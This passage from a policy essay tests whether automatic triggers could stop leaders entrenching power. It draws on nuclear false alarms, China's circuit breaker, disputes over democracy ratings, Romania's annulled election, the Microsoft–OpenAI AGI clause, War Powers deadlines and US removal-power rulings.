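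The first of the computer faults occurred on 9 November 1979. A simulated attack, meant for testing, got into the live display at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles, and computers automatically passed the warning on to other command centres. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a report to President Carter, attached to the White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute, officers saw that something was wrong, because satellites showed no launches and radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on the screen. Participants in a conference judged the warning false in under six minutes, and no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

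Some precautions had already begun. NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war had taken off without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Brown's account may also be too reassuring, since the National Security Archive later reported that NORAD had concluded, eight minutes after the warning appeared, that an attack was under way.

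The other computer fault happened in June 1980, when a failed chip replaced zeros with twos in the messages NORAD sent to other command posts. Screens at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles and then many more. The duty controller ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers on the screens followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Hart and Goldwater judged the engine starts prudent, because bombers had very little time to escape an attack and many more decisions were needed before they could be sent on a bombing mission.

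The best-known false alarm occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more to a bunker near Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. Petrov judged the alarm false because he believed the United States would begin a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana probably caused the alarm, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) in *False alarm, nuclear danger*.

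In the model's terms, Petrov was correcting for a low *p*. Attacks were extremely rare, and this alarm looked more like a fault than the kind of attack he expected. An automatic launch rule would not have allowed that judgment, or Vasily Arkhipov's on the Soviet submarine in 1962.

Accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war usually overstate the danger. Several layers of command stood above him. According to Chatham House, the next step could have been a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces to receive a launch order. Soviet practice did not allow a launch based on warnings from only one set of satellites.

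These cases support the assumption that people can recognise false alarms, even within minutes. They cannot show that *d* is high, because no real attack ever came. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem, asking whether officers who had handled stray data so well could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The record also does not show that the good judgment was reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that the same errors could have led to something worse at a time of high tension or during a Soviet missile test.

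The officers could be quick because they could check missiles on the screen against independent satellite and radar data. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* argues that the most important strategic role of such sensors has been to reassure leaders that they were not under attack. If the model included a second indicator with the same error rates and independent errors, about 80% of the alarms raised by both would be real, but requiring both would catch only 81% of attempts. Independent indicators are much harder to find in politics. A war or a disputed election could set off both an indicator based on emergency decrees and one based on troop movements, even if no one was attempting entrenchment.

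The US military also changed its rules afterwards. Before June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that in most conditions the officer now first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. After seeing how often false alarms would otherwise trigger the alert, the military added this brief check even though alerting the bombers was easy to do and reverse.

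### China's stock-market circuit breaker

At the start of 2016, China introduced a fully automatic response to sharp moves in share prices. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from its previous close, trading would stop across the market for 15 minutes. A 7% move would stop trading for the day. After a crash in 2015, the regulator wanted to give investors time to cool off and to dampen swings caused by automated trading.

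Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 p.m. the index had fallen 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the index reached the first limit at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

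The index was accurate, the threshold was public and the exchanges stopped trading as the rule required. The regulator's spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect" (Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). The regulator also said the rule had a "magnet effect", in which investors sold as the index neared the limit, which sped up the fall (Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*).

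A magnet effect could arise because investors who expect the market to close may sell now, even at a poor price, to avoid being stuck with their shares. If many do this, they push the index to the limit. The evidence that this happened in China is suggestive but not conclusive. Jian and colleagues studied minute-by-minute prices of stock index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date. As the index approached the 5% limit, prices were no more likely to fall in any given minute, and ordinary volatility did not rise significantly, but sudden price jumps became more common. For each percentage point the index moved closer to the limit, the chance of a jump in a given minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6%. Trading volume also rose, as one would expect if investors were hurrying to sell.

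To check whether any steep fall would have the same effect, Jian and colleagues looked at a week in June 2015 when the index twice fell more than 5% and no breaker existed. They found no significant link between jumps and the distance to where the limit would have been. But the estimate was in the same direction as in January 2016, and the main result rests on ten jumps over four days, so the contrast between the two periods is weaker than it first appears.

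Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which fear of a halt makes prices more volatile as the limit approaches. They found matching patterns in US futures from 2013 to 2020, which Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. But a market that has fallen nearly 7% in a day might be volatile anyway, and the comparison with a market without a breaker comes only from their model. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found instead that trading slowed and volatility eased as prices approached the threshold. The design of the breaker probably matters a good deal. Hui Chen, a co-author of the 2024 model, told Vereckey that China had set its limit too tight for a market that was already so volatile.

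The American breaker also shows that false alarms can come in clusters. According to Vereckey, it stopped the market once between 1988 and the start of 2020, and then four times in ten days when the Covid pandemic began. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning in March 2020, and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts. A political trigger might also go unused for decades and then misfire repeatedly during a war or an epidemic. Freezing a government's powers would do the most harm at those times, so the average harm *C* would be higher than an estimate based on a calm month.

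A known trigger can also change how people behave before it fires. A government with no plan to entrench itself might still rush through contracts and decrees if it expected to lose its computing budget when an indicator reached a certain level. Its haste would push the indicator up. If this raised the misfire rate from 2% to 4%, *L* would have to exceed about 55*C*. A real plotter would have the same reason to hurry, which would leave the automatic response less time to work.

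The comparison with politics is limited because millions of investors were reacting to one number that changed every second, whereas a seizure of power involves fewer people and slower signals. The Chinese circuit breaker was only a short hold on trading, so it shows that even a mild, temporary measure can do harm if people fear being trapped by it.

China's regulator could correct its mistake overnight because it had the power to suspend the circuit breaker. A safeguard built to survive a hostile majority would be much harder to withdraw if it misfired as badly, and the false alarms would continue until it was withdrawn.

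## Indicators that can be disputed or gamed

China's circuit breaker at least responded to a share index, a number nobody disputed. Premise 4 of the argument from speed is that an indicator can distinguish entrenchment from ordinary politics quickly and reliably enough, but politics has no comparable number. Legislators who wanted a trigger would have to choose among experts' ratings of democracy, acts listed in a law in advance, and technical facts about who controls AI.

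### Expert ratings

V-Dem's indices, which recorded the steep US decline of 2025, are the obvious ratings to use, but they are slow. V-Dem asks its experts once a year to score each country as it stood on 31 December, and it published the scores for 2025 in March 2026. If a leader shut down the courts in January, no published score would reflect it for about 14 months. Experts also score elections only in election years, so the 2025 US election scores describe the vote of November 2024. The largest one-year fall in the dataset, which goes back to 1789, is that of the Netherlands in 1940, when the German army conquered the country in five days.

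V-Dem could survey its experts more often, but the scores would still be uncertain. Its best estimate of the United States' 2025 score on the liberal democracy index is 0.57, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62. If a law froze part of the government's budget whenever the score fell below 0.6, the government could fairly reply that the true value might be above the threshold.

Scores can also change after publication. V-Dem lets experts correct their past ratings, and its *Download the data* (2026) warns that comparing scores from different editions can mislead. Nord and colleagues count a country as becoming more autocratic once its electoral democracy score has fallen by 0.1 from the start of an episode. Sierra Leone and Sudan met that test in the 2025 report and narrowly missed it in 2026. South Korea went from being listed as declining to nearly being listed as improving in a year. In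 a commentary printed in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the start and end dates of such episodes arbitrary in many respects and some of the report's conclusions overstated.

A leader who knew the rule could avoid or delay triggering it. A fall of 0.09 would only put the country on a watchlist, and a leader who acted in early January would have the longest wait before the next scores.

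Some scholars doubt the expert ratings themselves. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng checked for a worldwide decline in democracy using facts that need little judgment, such as whether the ruling party lost an election, and found little sign of one. Ruling parties and leaders have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Winners' vote shares have, if anything, shrunk, and leaders are not evading term limits more often. Little and Meng suggest that experts may have become harsher as news coverage of democratic decline grew, or that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that such facts miss. They think bias explains at least some of the gap between these facts and the ratings.

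V-Dem's own researchers, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that they had found no evidence of raters growing more pessimistic, and that apparently objective counts also depend on hidden judgments. They argued that election results would show little because, in most recent cases of backsliding, leaders have weakened the press, the courts and civil society while leaving elections in place. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that, among experts surveyed on American democracy, those who had rated countries for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict the experts' scores and reported a decline. Little and Meng responded in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that this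 decline was tiny and well within the margin of error, and that nobody had disputed their central finding that electoral competition had not weakened.

A later experiment, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025), tested directly whether gloom about the world biases experts' ratings of single countries. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half answered a question about the world before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest did the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group's ratings were slightly gloomier, averaging 0.31 against 0.35, but the difference could easily be chance. The same ordering did make experts significantly gloomier about the quality of their country's restaurants, with averages of 0.63 and 0.71. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts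 can keep their own subject separate from a general mood.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the margin of error on the democracy question allows for a gap of up to 0.11, so the effect could still be as large as the one on restaurants. A single earlier survey question is also a much weaker influence than ten years of alarming headlines.

The dispute is mostly about world averages. Little and Meng accept that Hungary and Venezuela have become less democratic, and they warn against using their own index to score individual countries, so a legislature could not simply adopt it instead. But a government whose budget was frozen because of a rating would need only a respectable argument that the raters were biased, and it could find one in the published debate. The raters would also know what response their scores would trigger. V-Dem typically has five or more experts rate each item, and some of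 them might shade their answers to cause or prevent that response.

### Listed acts

According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025), subjective measures are more open to bias, while objective ones may miss forms of erosion that are hard to measure. A list of forbidden acts is a relatively objective measure. If a president dissolves the legislature, the public knows within minutes, as it did in Peru.

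A president can shut down a parliament without dissolving it, as Tunisia's did in 2021. On 25 July, President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament for 30 days, a suspension he later extended indefinitely. He cited an article of the constitution that gave the president emergency powers in the face of imminent danger, though the same article required parliament to remain in session and forbade the president to dissolve it. Saied dissolved parliament only in March 2022, after its members had met online and voted to cancel his measures. By then he had been ruling by decree for months. A response triggered when a president "dissolves the legislature" would have come eight months late. The constitution provided for a court that could have ruled on whether the suspension was lawful, but politicians had never agreed on its members.

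A trigger that covered any suspension of parliament would have caught Saied on the first day, but it would also catch the British government, which routinely suspends Parliament between sessions. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government announced a five-week suspension shortly before the deadline for leaving the European Union, saying it needed a new session to present its legislative programme. The Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful two weeks after it began. Legislators could try to separate routine suspensions from attempts to seize power by setting a limit of, say, 14 days, but a leader could evade it by suspending parliament for 13 days and then finding a reason to do it again.

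Defiance of a final court order takes much longer to establish, since a government can appeal for months before the order is final. It can also claim to be complying. In March 2025 US officials deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, although an immigration judge had barred his removal to that country. A government lawyer called the deportation an administrative error. The Supreme Court ruled on 10 April that the government had to "facilitate" his release from custody there, but told the trial judge to respect the president's authority over foreign affairs.

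The administration argued that "facilitate" meant removing obstacles on the American side, and that no court could make a president negotiate with another state. It also said that Abrego Garcia belonged to a violent gang, which he denies. Critics called the administration's response defiance. Officials brought him back in June to face criminal charges. Anyone enforcing an automatic rule against defiance that spring would have had to decide what "facilitate" meant. That is a judge's job, so the trigger would have depended on the kind of deliberation it was meant to replace.

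### Romania's annulled election

Covert acts, such as secretly manipulating an election, are the hardest to list. Romania had to deal with such an allegation in two weeks.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been in single digits in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, came second, and the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the run-off by fewer than 3,000 votes. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

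On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified reports by the intelligence services and the interior ministry. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the election campaign. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had been almost silent until then. One user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. The domestic intelligence service also counted more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. The interior ministry compared the TikTok campaign to one Russia had run in Ukraine, but the documents did not prove who had directed it or show that anyone had altered the vote count. Russia denied involvement.

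Two days later the court unanimously annulled the whole election, after Romanians abroad had started voting in the second round. It found that hidden campaign funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI had kept candidates from competing on equal terms. Election law let candidates and parties request an annulment within three days of the vote. That period had passed, and the court acted on its own initiative, relying on its general constitutional duty to oversee presidential elections.

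Ciolacu, who had just lost, called the decision the only correct solution. But Lasconi, who would have faced Georgescu in the run-off, said the state had trampled on democracy. Iohannis, whose term was due to end on 21 December, stayed in office until he resigned in February.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, published an urgent report in January 2025. It declined to judge the Romanian decision but set out standards that the decision would have had trouble meeting. In its view, a court should annul an election on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances that the law clearly defines. The court should say exactly which violations occurred and on what evidence, and the violations must be serious enough to have affected the result. It should not rely solely on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot verify. The commission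 also considered violations through online campaigning especially hard to prove.

In December 2024 the Romanian news outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced part of the TikTok campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party said it had paid for a general campaign about voting, which others had altered without its knowledge. In February 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a statement in which TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu. TikTok had an interest in saying so, because the Commission was investigating its handling of the election.

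In September 2025, Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu and 21 others over an alleged plot against the constitutional order, and described a Russian influence operation. Much of the alleged plot concerns armed men whom police stopped on their way to Bucharest after the annulment, so a conviction would not show that the annulment was justified. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won the repeat election in May 2025, from which the electoral authorities had barred Georgescu.

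The intelligence services were right that something had happened, since paid promotion and undeclared money are well documented. But by the court's deadline it was not clear who had directed the campaign or how many votes it had moved, and those two facts would decide whether this was an attempt to steal an election. An automatic trigger would have had even less evidence to act on. If it had fired whenever an intelligence service reported manipulation, a president who controlled that service could have cancelled any election. If it had required proof of who was responsible, it would not have fired before the run-off.

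### Technical facts

Facts about hardware and software look harder to dispute. A legislature could require data-centre operators to report weekly how many AI chips they run and for whom. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, so inspectors might have a usable figure within days.

Disputes over a trigger based on computing power would be about who controls the chips. Suppose the trigger fires when one party controls half of a country's AI chips. The president's office controls 30%, and a company run by a close ally controls 25%. The trigger fires only if the law treats the ally's chips as the president's, and the ally will say that the company is independent. An owner, a tenant who rents the chips and a government that can requisition them could each be said to control the same chips. A party trying to avoid the trigger could stop at 49%, rent chips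 abroad or divide them among friendly firms.

Sole command of military AI is harder to observe and easier to mistake for normal government. In many democracies the head of state or government lawfully commands the armed forces, so having a single person at the top is not a sign of a coup. It matters more whether the systems would carry out an illegal order, and whether anyone else must approve an order before the systems act. Only someone with access to the software and its settings can check either. Governments usually keep such details secret, often for good military reasons, and even an inspector with full access could miss a loyalty that someone had hidden in the software.

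A trigger could instead respond to features of AI systems that help a government control its people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, looked for such features in six systems:

- licence-plate cameras made by the company Flock Safety in the United States
- police vans with facial recognition in Britain
- an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to identify targets in Gaza
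- a policing platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang
- a facial-recognition payment system, Sfera, in the Moscow metro

The enabling features did not divide by type of regime, although they were expected to differ a great deal between democracies and autocracies. Both had wide data sharing between agencies, legal gaps and safeguards that users could ignore. In the United States, police must record why they search the licence-plate database, but investigators found entries too vague to audit. The Israeli military says that analysts check each target against international law and its own rules, while investigative reports say that some spent about 20 seconds on each one. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

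A trigger based on features like these would raise many false alarms in ordinary democracies, and false alarms are the error that matters most when real attempts are rare. It could also miss a change in how a system is used, since the police could use the Moscow metro's cameras against protesters without the cameras becoming more powerful. A measure of centralisation would miss networks like Flock's, which is spread over thousands of police forces, businesses and residents' associations. Sania and colleagues think this spread makes the network harder to regulate, since nobody is clearly responsible for misuse.

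The study is a limited guide to triggers. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and Sania and colleagues chose only systems with enough public documentation in English. They also set aside courts, auditors and a free press, which might hold abuse in check and may explain the differences between the countries. Amsterdam's welfare algorithm is the only one of the six systems that its operators formally dismantled, which they did after audits found bias. If courts, auditors and the press make the difference, a trigger would have to measure them, which would again require expert ratings.

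### A contract that turned on AGI

For almost seven years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI contained a technical trigger based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover the resulting system (Fortune, 2024).

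The party that decided whether the condition was met therefore stood to gain from deciding that it was. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The definition was also too loose to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when it had systems able to earn the maximum profit due to its early investors, about $100 billion. That is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, but it measures commercial success, so it could miss a system that transforms warfare without earning anything and count a very profitable chatbot that threatens no one.

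Even this definition did not end the dispute. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), citing press reports, relates that by mid-2025 OpenAI had considered whether an AI coding agent would justify invoking the clause. Microsoft wanted the clause removed and was thinking of abandoning the negotiations. People inside OpenAI also argued over a research paper that sorted AI into levels of capability, because a published scale might have made it harder to claim AGI later.

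In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI said it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft could also use OpenAI's technology to work towards AGI, but its models would be subject to limits on computing power until AGI was declared.

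Six months later the companies replaced the condition with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence would be non-exclusive and run until 2032, and that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read the quoted phrase as the end of the clause. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published in July, describes a further revision in which Microsoft gave up exclusive access, although the April terms had already made the licence non-exclusive.

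The clause never took effect. The companies tried a general description, a sum of money and a panel before settling on fixed dates, the one condition that neither side could dispute or bring forward. That supports using deadlines like those in the hazardous-waste law. However, the comparison makes political triggers look more workable than they are, because OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate while each still needed the other, and a plotter close to success would have no reason to negotiate.

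### Control over the measurer

An actor who cannot avoid triggering an indicator may be able to influence the people who produce it. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said the figures had been rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad.

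Trump offered no evidence of rigging. The bureau revises its figures every month as late replies from employers arrive. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. The administration argued that the revisions had become too large for the public to trust the numbers. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that Trump wanted his own people there to make the figures more transparent and reliable. In September the bureau estimated that it had overcounted jobs by 911,000 in the year to March 2025, and the White House said that this proved Trump right. Large errors justify improving a survey, but they are not evidence that anyone falsified the results.

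There is no evidence that officials have altered the figures since the dismissal. The dismissal matters for premise 4 because it was legal, took a few hours and followed directly from an unwelcome number. If Congress adopted the automatic unemployment benefits that Skladany proposes, the president could not stop the payments without a new law, but could replace the head of the agency whose figures trigger them. Many people would then doubt the numbers even if the new head were honest.

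Argentina's experience shows the risk of tying money to a threshold. After its 2001 debt default, it issued securities that paid out only if the economy grew faster than a set rate, about 3.2% for 2013. Early official estimates put growth that year at 4.9%. In 2014 the statistics office made a long-overdue change to the base year, and the figure came out at 3%. Argentina paid nothing. Investors sued, and in 2023 a judge in London ruled that the government had applied the terms wrongly and owed them about €1.3 billion. The correction took nine years, even though the investors could sue in a foreign court. Citizens challenging a false indicator of entrenchment would have to sue in the courts of the country where the entrenchment was happening.

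## Who carries out the response, and what happens if they are captured

Premise 5 of the argument from speed is that whoever carries out the response will be outside the entrencher's control. That is hard to arrange when the entrencher is a head of government, which nonplus estimates is the most likely case. In the United States, the president can dismiss the Treasury officials who make payments, the prosecutors who bring cases and the generals who move troops. Federal judges serve for life, but the marshals who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department.

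Many rules that people call automatic take effect only after an official finds that something has happened. The official can put off the finding indefinitely or read the condition so narrowly that nothing meets it. A president could therefore block the response without ordering the official to break the law.

### Egypt and the ban on aid after a coup

Since the 1980s, Congress has barred most aid to a foreign government if the military removes the country's elected leader by coup or decree. The ban takes effect without a further vote. On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army, led by General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, removed Mohamed Morsi, whom Egyptians had elected president a year earlier. Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in US military aid.

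The Obama administration never decided whether this was a coup. Three weeks later the State Department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, said that the law did not require a formal finding and that making one was not in the national interest. The administration had serious reasons, because millions of Egyptians had demonstrated against Morsi, the aid helped to sustain Egypt's peace treaty with Israel, and officials feared losing their influence over the generals. In October, after security forces had killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters, the administration held back some aircraft, missiles and cash, but as a matter of policy, not because of the ban. In January 2014 Congress itself passed an exception for Egypt.

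The State Department has been faster when less was at stake. It took one day to find that the Myanmar army's seizure of power in February 2021 was a coup, but little US aid went to the country's government. In 2023, it took 11 weeks to make the same finding about Niger, where the United States had about 1,000 troops and a drone base.

Congress had made the aid cutoff automatic but had not required anyone to make the finding that triggers it. It could set a deadline, so that aid would stop 30 days after any irregular removal of an elected leader unless Congress voted to continue it. This would close only part of the gap, because the officials responsible for stopping the payments would still work for the president.

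### The 60-day clock and the war with Iran

The War Powers Resolution sets a 60-day deadline, which Obama avoided over Libya by adopting the State Department legal adviser's narrow reading of "hostilities". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice normally settles legal questions within the executive branch, disagreed with that reading, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026). A president who can choose between his own lawyers' readings has a good chance of finding one that suits him.

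The war with Iran tested the deadline again in 2026. The United States began attacking on 28 February without authorisation from Congress. President Trump reported the attacks to Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ran out on 1 May. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that because of a ceasefire "the 60-day clock pauses or stops", according to OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026). On 1 May, Trump wrote to Congress that US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since 7 April and that the hostilities had "terminated".

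The administration had precedents for this position. During the Gulf tanker war of 1987–88, the Reagan administration reported its clashes with Iran as separate incidents, so that each restarted the clock, and the Obama and Biden administrations later did much the same in Iraq and Syria. When the US Navy began protecting merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz in May, Hegseth called this a separate operation, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said US forces would fire only if fired on first.

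Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, replies that earlier presidents mostly used this argument for actions they could plausibly present as unrelated. In this case, the navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and Trump was threatening to resume the attacks at any moment. US forces had also fired on and seized an Iranian-flagged ship on 19 April. The law covers imminent hostilities as well as actual fighting, and Anderson finds it hard to argue that hostilities were no longer imminent.

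On 23 June the Senate voted 50 to 48 to adopt a resolution, already passed by the House, directing the president to withdraw US forces from hostilities against Iran. A White House official said the resolution had "no significance", because there were no hostilities to withdraw from, and attributed the result to Republican absences (ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026)). The resolution was not binding. Congress intended the 1973 law to let majorities in both houses order a withdrawal without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court rejected that kind of power in a 1983 immigration case. A binding order now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

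Fighting resumed two weeks later. Trump notified Congress that hostilities had restarted on 7 July, which opened a new 60-day window. He blamed Iran for attacking commercial ships in violation of a memorandum of 17 June, and said that lawmakers who opposed the war were helping Iran (The Straits Times, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). On 24 September, 79 days after the restart, the Senate voted 50 to 49 to reject another resolution to end the war. An Iranian-American advocacy group sued the same day (Hurowitz, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*, 2026). Federal courts have dismissed every earlier lawsuit over the 60-day limit without deciding whether the president had broken it.

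According to Anderson, a president complies at the 60-day mark mainly out of his own sense of duty. Anderson still thinks the law has some effect. Trump has called the limit unconstitutional, yet he adjusted the pace and scope of operations so he could claim to respect it. A president might accept that much inconvenience in a foreign war, but someone close to taking permanent power would have far more to gain by ignoring the limit.

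Autonomous weapons could weaken the clock further. In November 2025 the administration argued that its strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs were not hostilities, because the strikes came mostly from drones launched too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. If that reading stands, a president could fight a long war with autonomous weapons without starting the clock.

### Officials the president cannot dismiss

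One remedy is to give the job to someone the president cannot dismiss. Congress tried this in 1985 with a law that automatically cut spending whenever the deficit exceeded an annual target. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would calculate the cuts, and the president would have to order them without changes. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement by seven votes to two. Congress could remove the Comptroller General, and the majority held that an officer answerable to Congress could not carry out the laws. Justice White dissented, arguing that the removal power mattered little in practice because Congress could use it only with the president's agreement or a two-thirds majority.

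In 1987 Congress gave the calculation for automatic spending cuts to the president's own budget director. The rule could still produce cuts that a president opposed. Under a later version, President Obama ordered about $85 billion of cuts in March 2013, although he thought them foolish. The cuts embarrassed him but did not threaten his hold on office, so his compliance is weak evidence about how a leader trying to entrench himself would behave.

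Until recently, Congress could also create a commission whose members the president appointed but could dismiss only for cause, an arrangement the Supreme Court had accepted in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, because they did not fit his priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court upheld the dismissal of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 precedent.

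Chief Justice Roberts's argument for the majority is partly about tyranny. The framers chose a single president so that the public would know whom to blame, and some of them considered this the best protection against monarchy. Officials who carry out the law must answer to the president, and the president answers to voters. The majority added that commissioners protected from the president often end up serving Congress instead, and that Slaughter's position would let Congress take most departments away from the president.

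This reasoning is strongest while elections work. An entrencher aims to stop answering to voters, and if a president succeeds in this, the officials who answer to the president no longer answer to the public either. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented on other grounds, arguing that the Constitution has no provision on dismissing officials and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

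The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the ruling's limits. The justices did not decide whether it covers specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency's leaders. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". Congress could therefore consider making the Federal Reserve the executor, but this might put the governors' protection at risk. The dissenters pointed out that the majority had not explained how closely the bank must resemble its predecessors to keep its exemption, and a power to freeze a president's payments would make it very different from them.

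Together, the rulings allow Congress to employ an independent auditor who reports on the executive, but probably not an independent federal officer who acts on the report. Congress can still make it harder for an agency to act. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party, but warns that such rules might leave an agency slow or unable to act.

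A commission's paralysis could be useful if it hurt the leader. For example, autonomous police systems could lose their funding unless four of five commissioners signed a certificate, with no more than three of the five from one party. If the president dismissed the two minority members, too few would remain to sign, and the money would stop. The president could still look for compliant replacements whom the Senate would confirm. The two minority members could also refuse to sign when the government had done nothing wrong, and the Treasury would still have to cut off the money.

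Federal employees have also had practical independence from the president. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, argues that a president could not in practice control nearly 3 million employees, who could delay an order or quietly misread it. An AI system trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo for agreement with the president's wishes. Rozenshtein thinks such tools could give presidents the complete control they are entitled to under the legal theory. That would remove a practical protection that covers far more people than the legal one removed in Slaughter's case.

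### Executors abroad

The African Union suspended Egypt two days after the 2013 military takeover that the Obama administration declined to call a coup. Its member states have agreed since 2000 to exclude governments that take power unconstitutionally. Its 15-member Peace and Security Council, which a general who seizes power in one country cannot dismiss, usually acts within days or weeks. The council suspended Mali in 2020, Guinea and Sudan in 2021, Burkina Faso in 2022, and Niger and Gabon in 2023.

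Suspension from the African Union keeps a country out of the union's meetings, which a military ruler can usually tolerate. The officers who took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger stayed in office. The union's rules also bar coup leaders from standing in the elections that restore constitutional government, but Egypt rejoined in 2014 just after Sisi, who had led the coup there, won the presidency. The suspensions are not really automatic either. When Chad's president died in April 2021, a military council led by his son took over and set the constitution aside. The union did not suspend Chad, which was fighting rebels and was an important military partner against jihadist groups.

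The African Union has been weakest against leaders who extend their own rule. Its 2007 charter on democracy makes constitutional changes that infringe the principles of democratic change of government grounds for a response. In 2020 Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, held a referendum on a new constitution and argued that it reset the two-term limit. The opposition boycotted the vote. Condé won a third term that October, and the union did not suspend Guinea. In September 2021 soldiers overthrew him, and the union suspended Guinea five days later.

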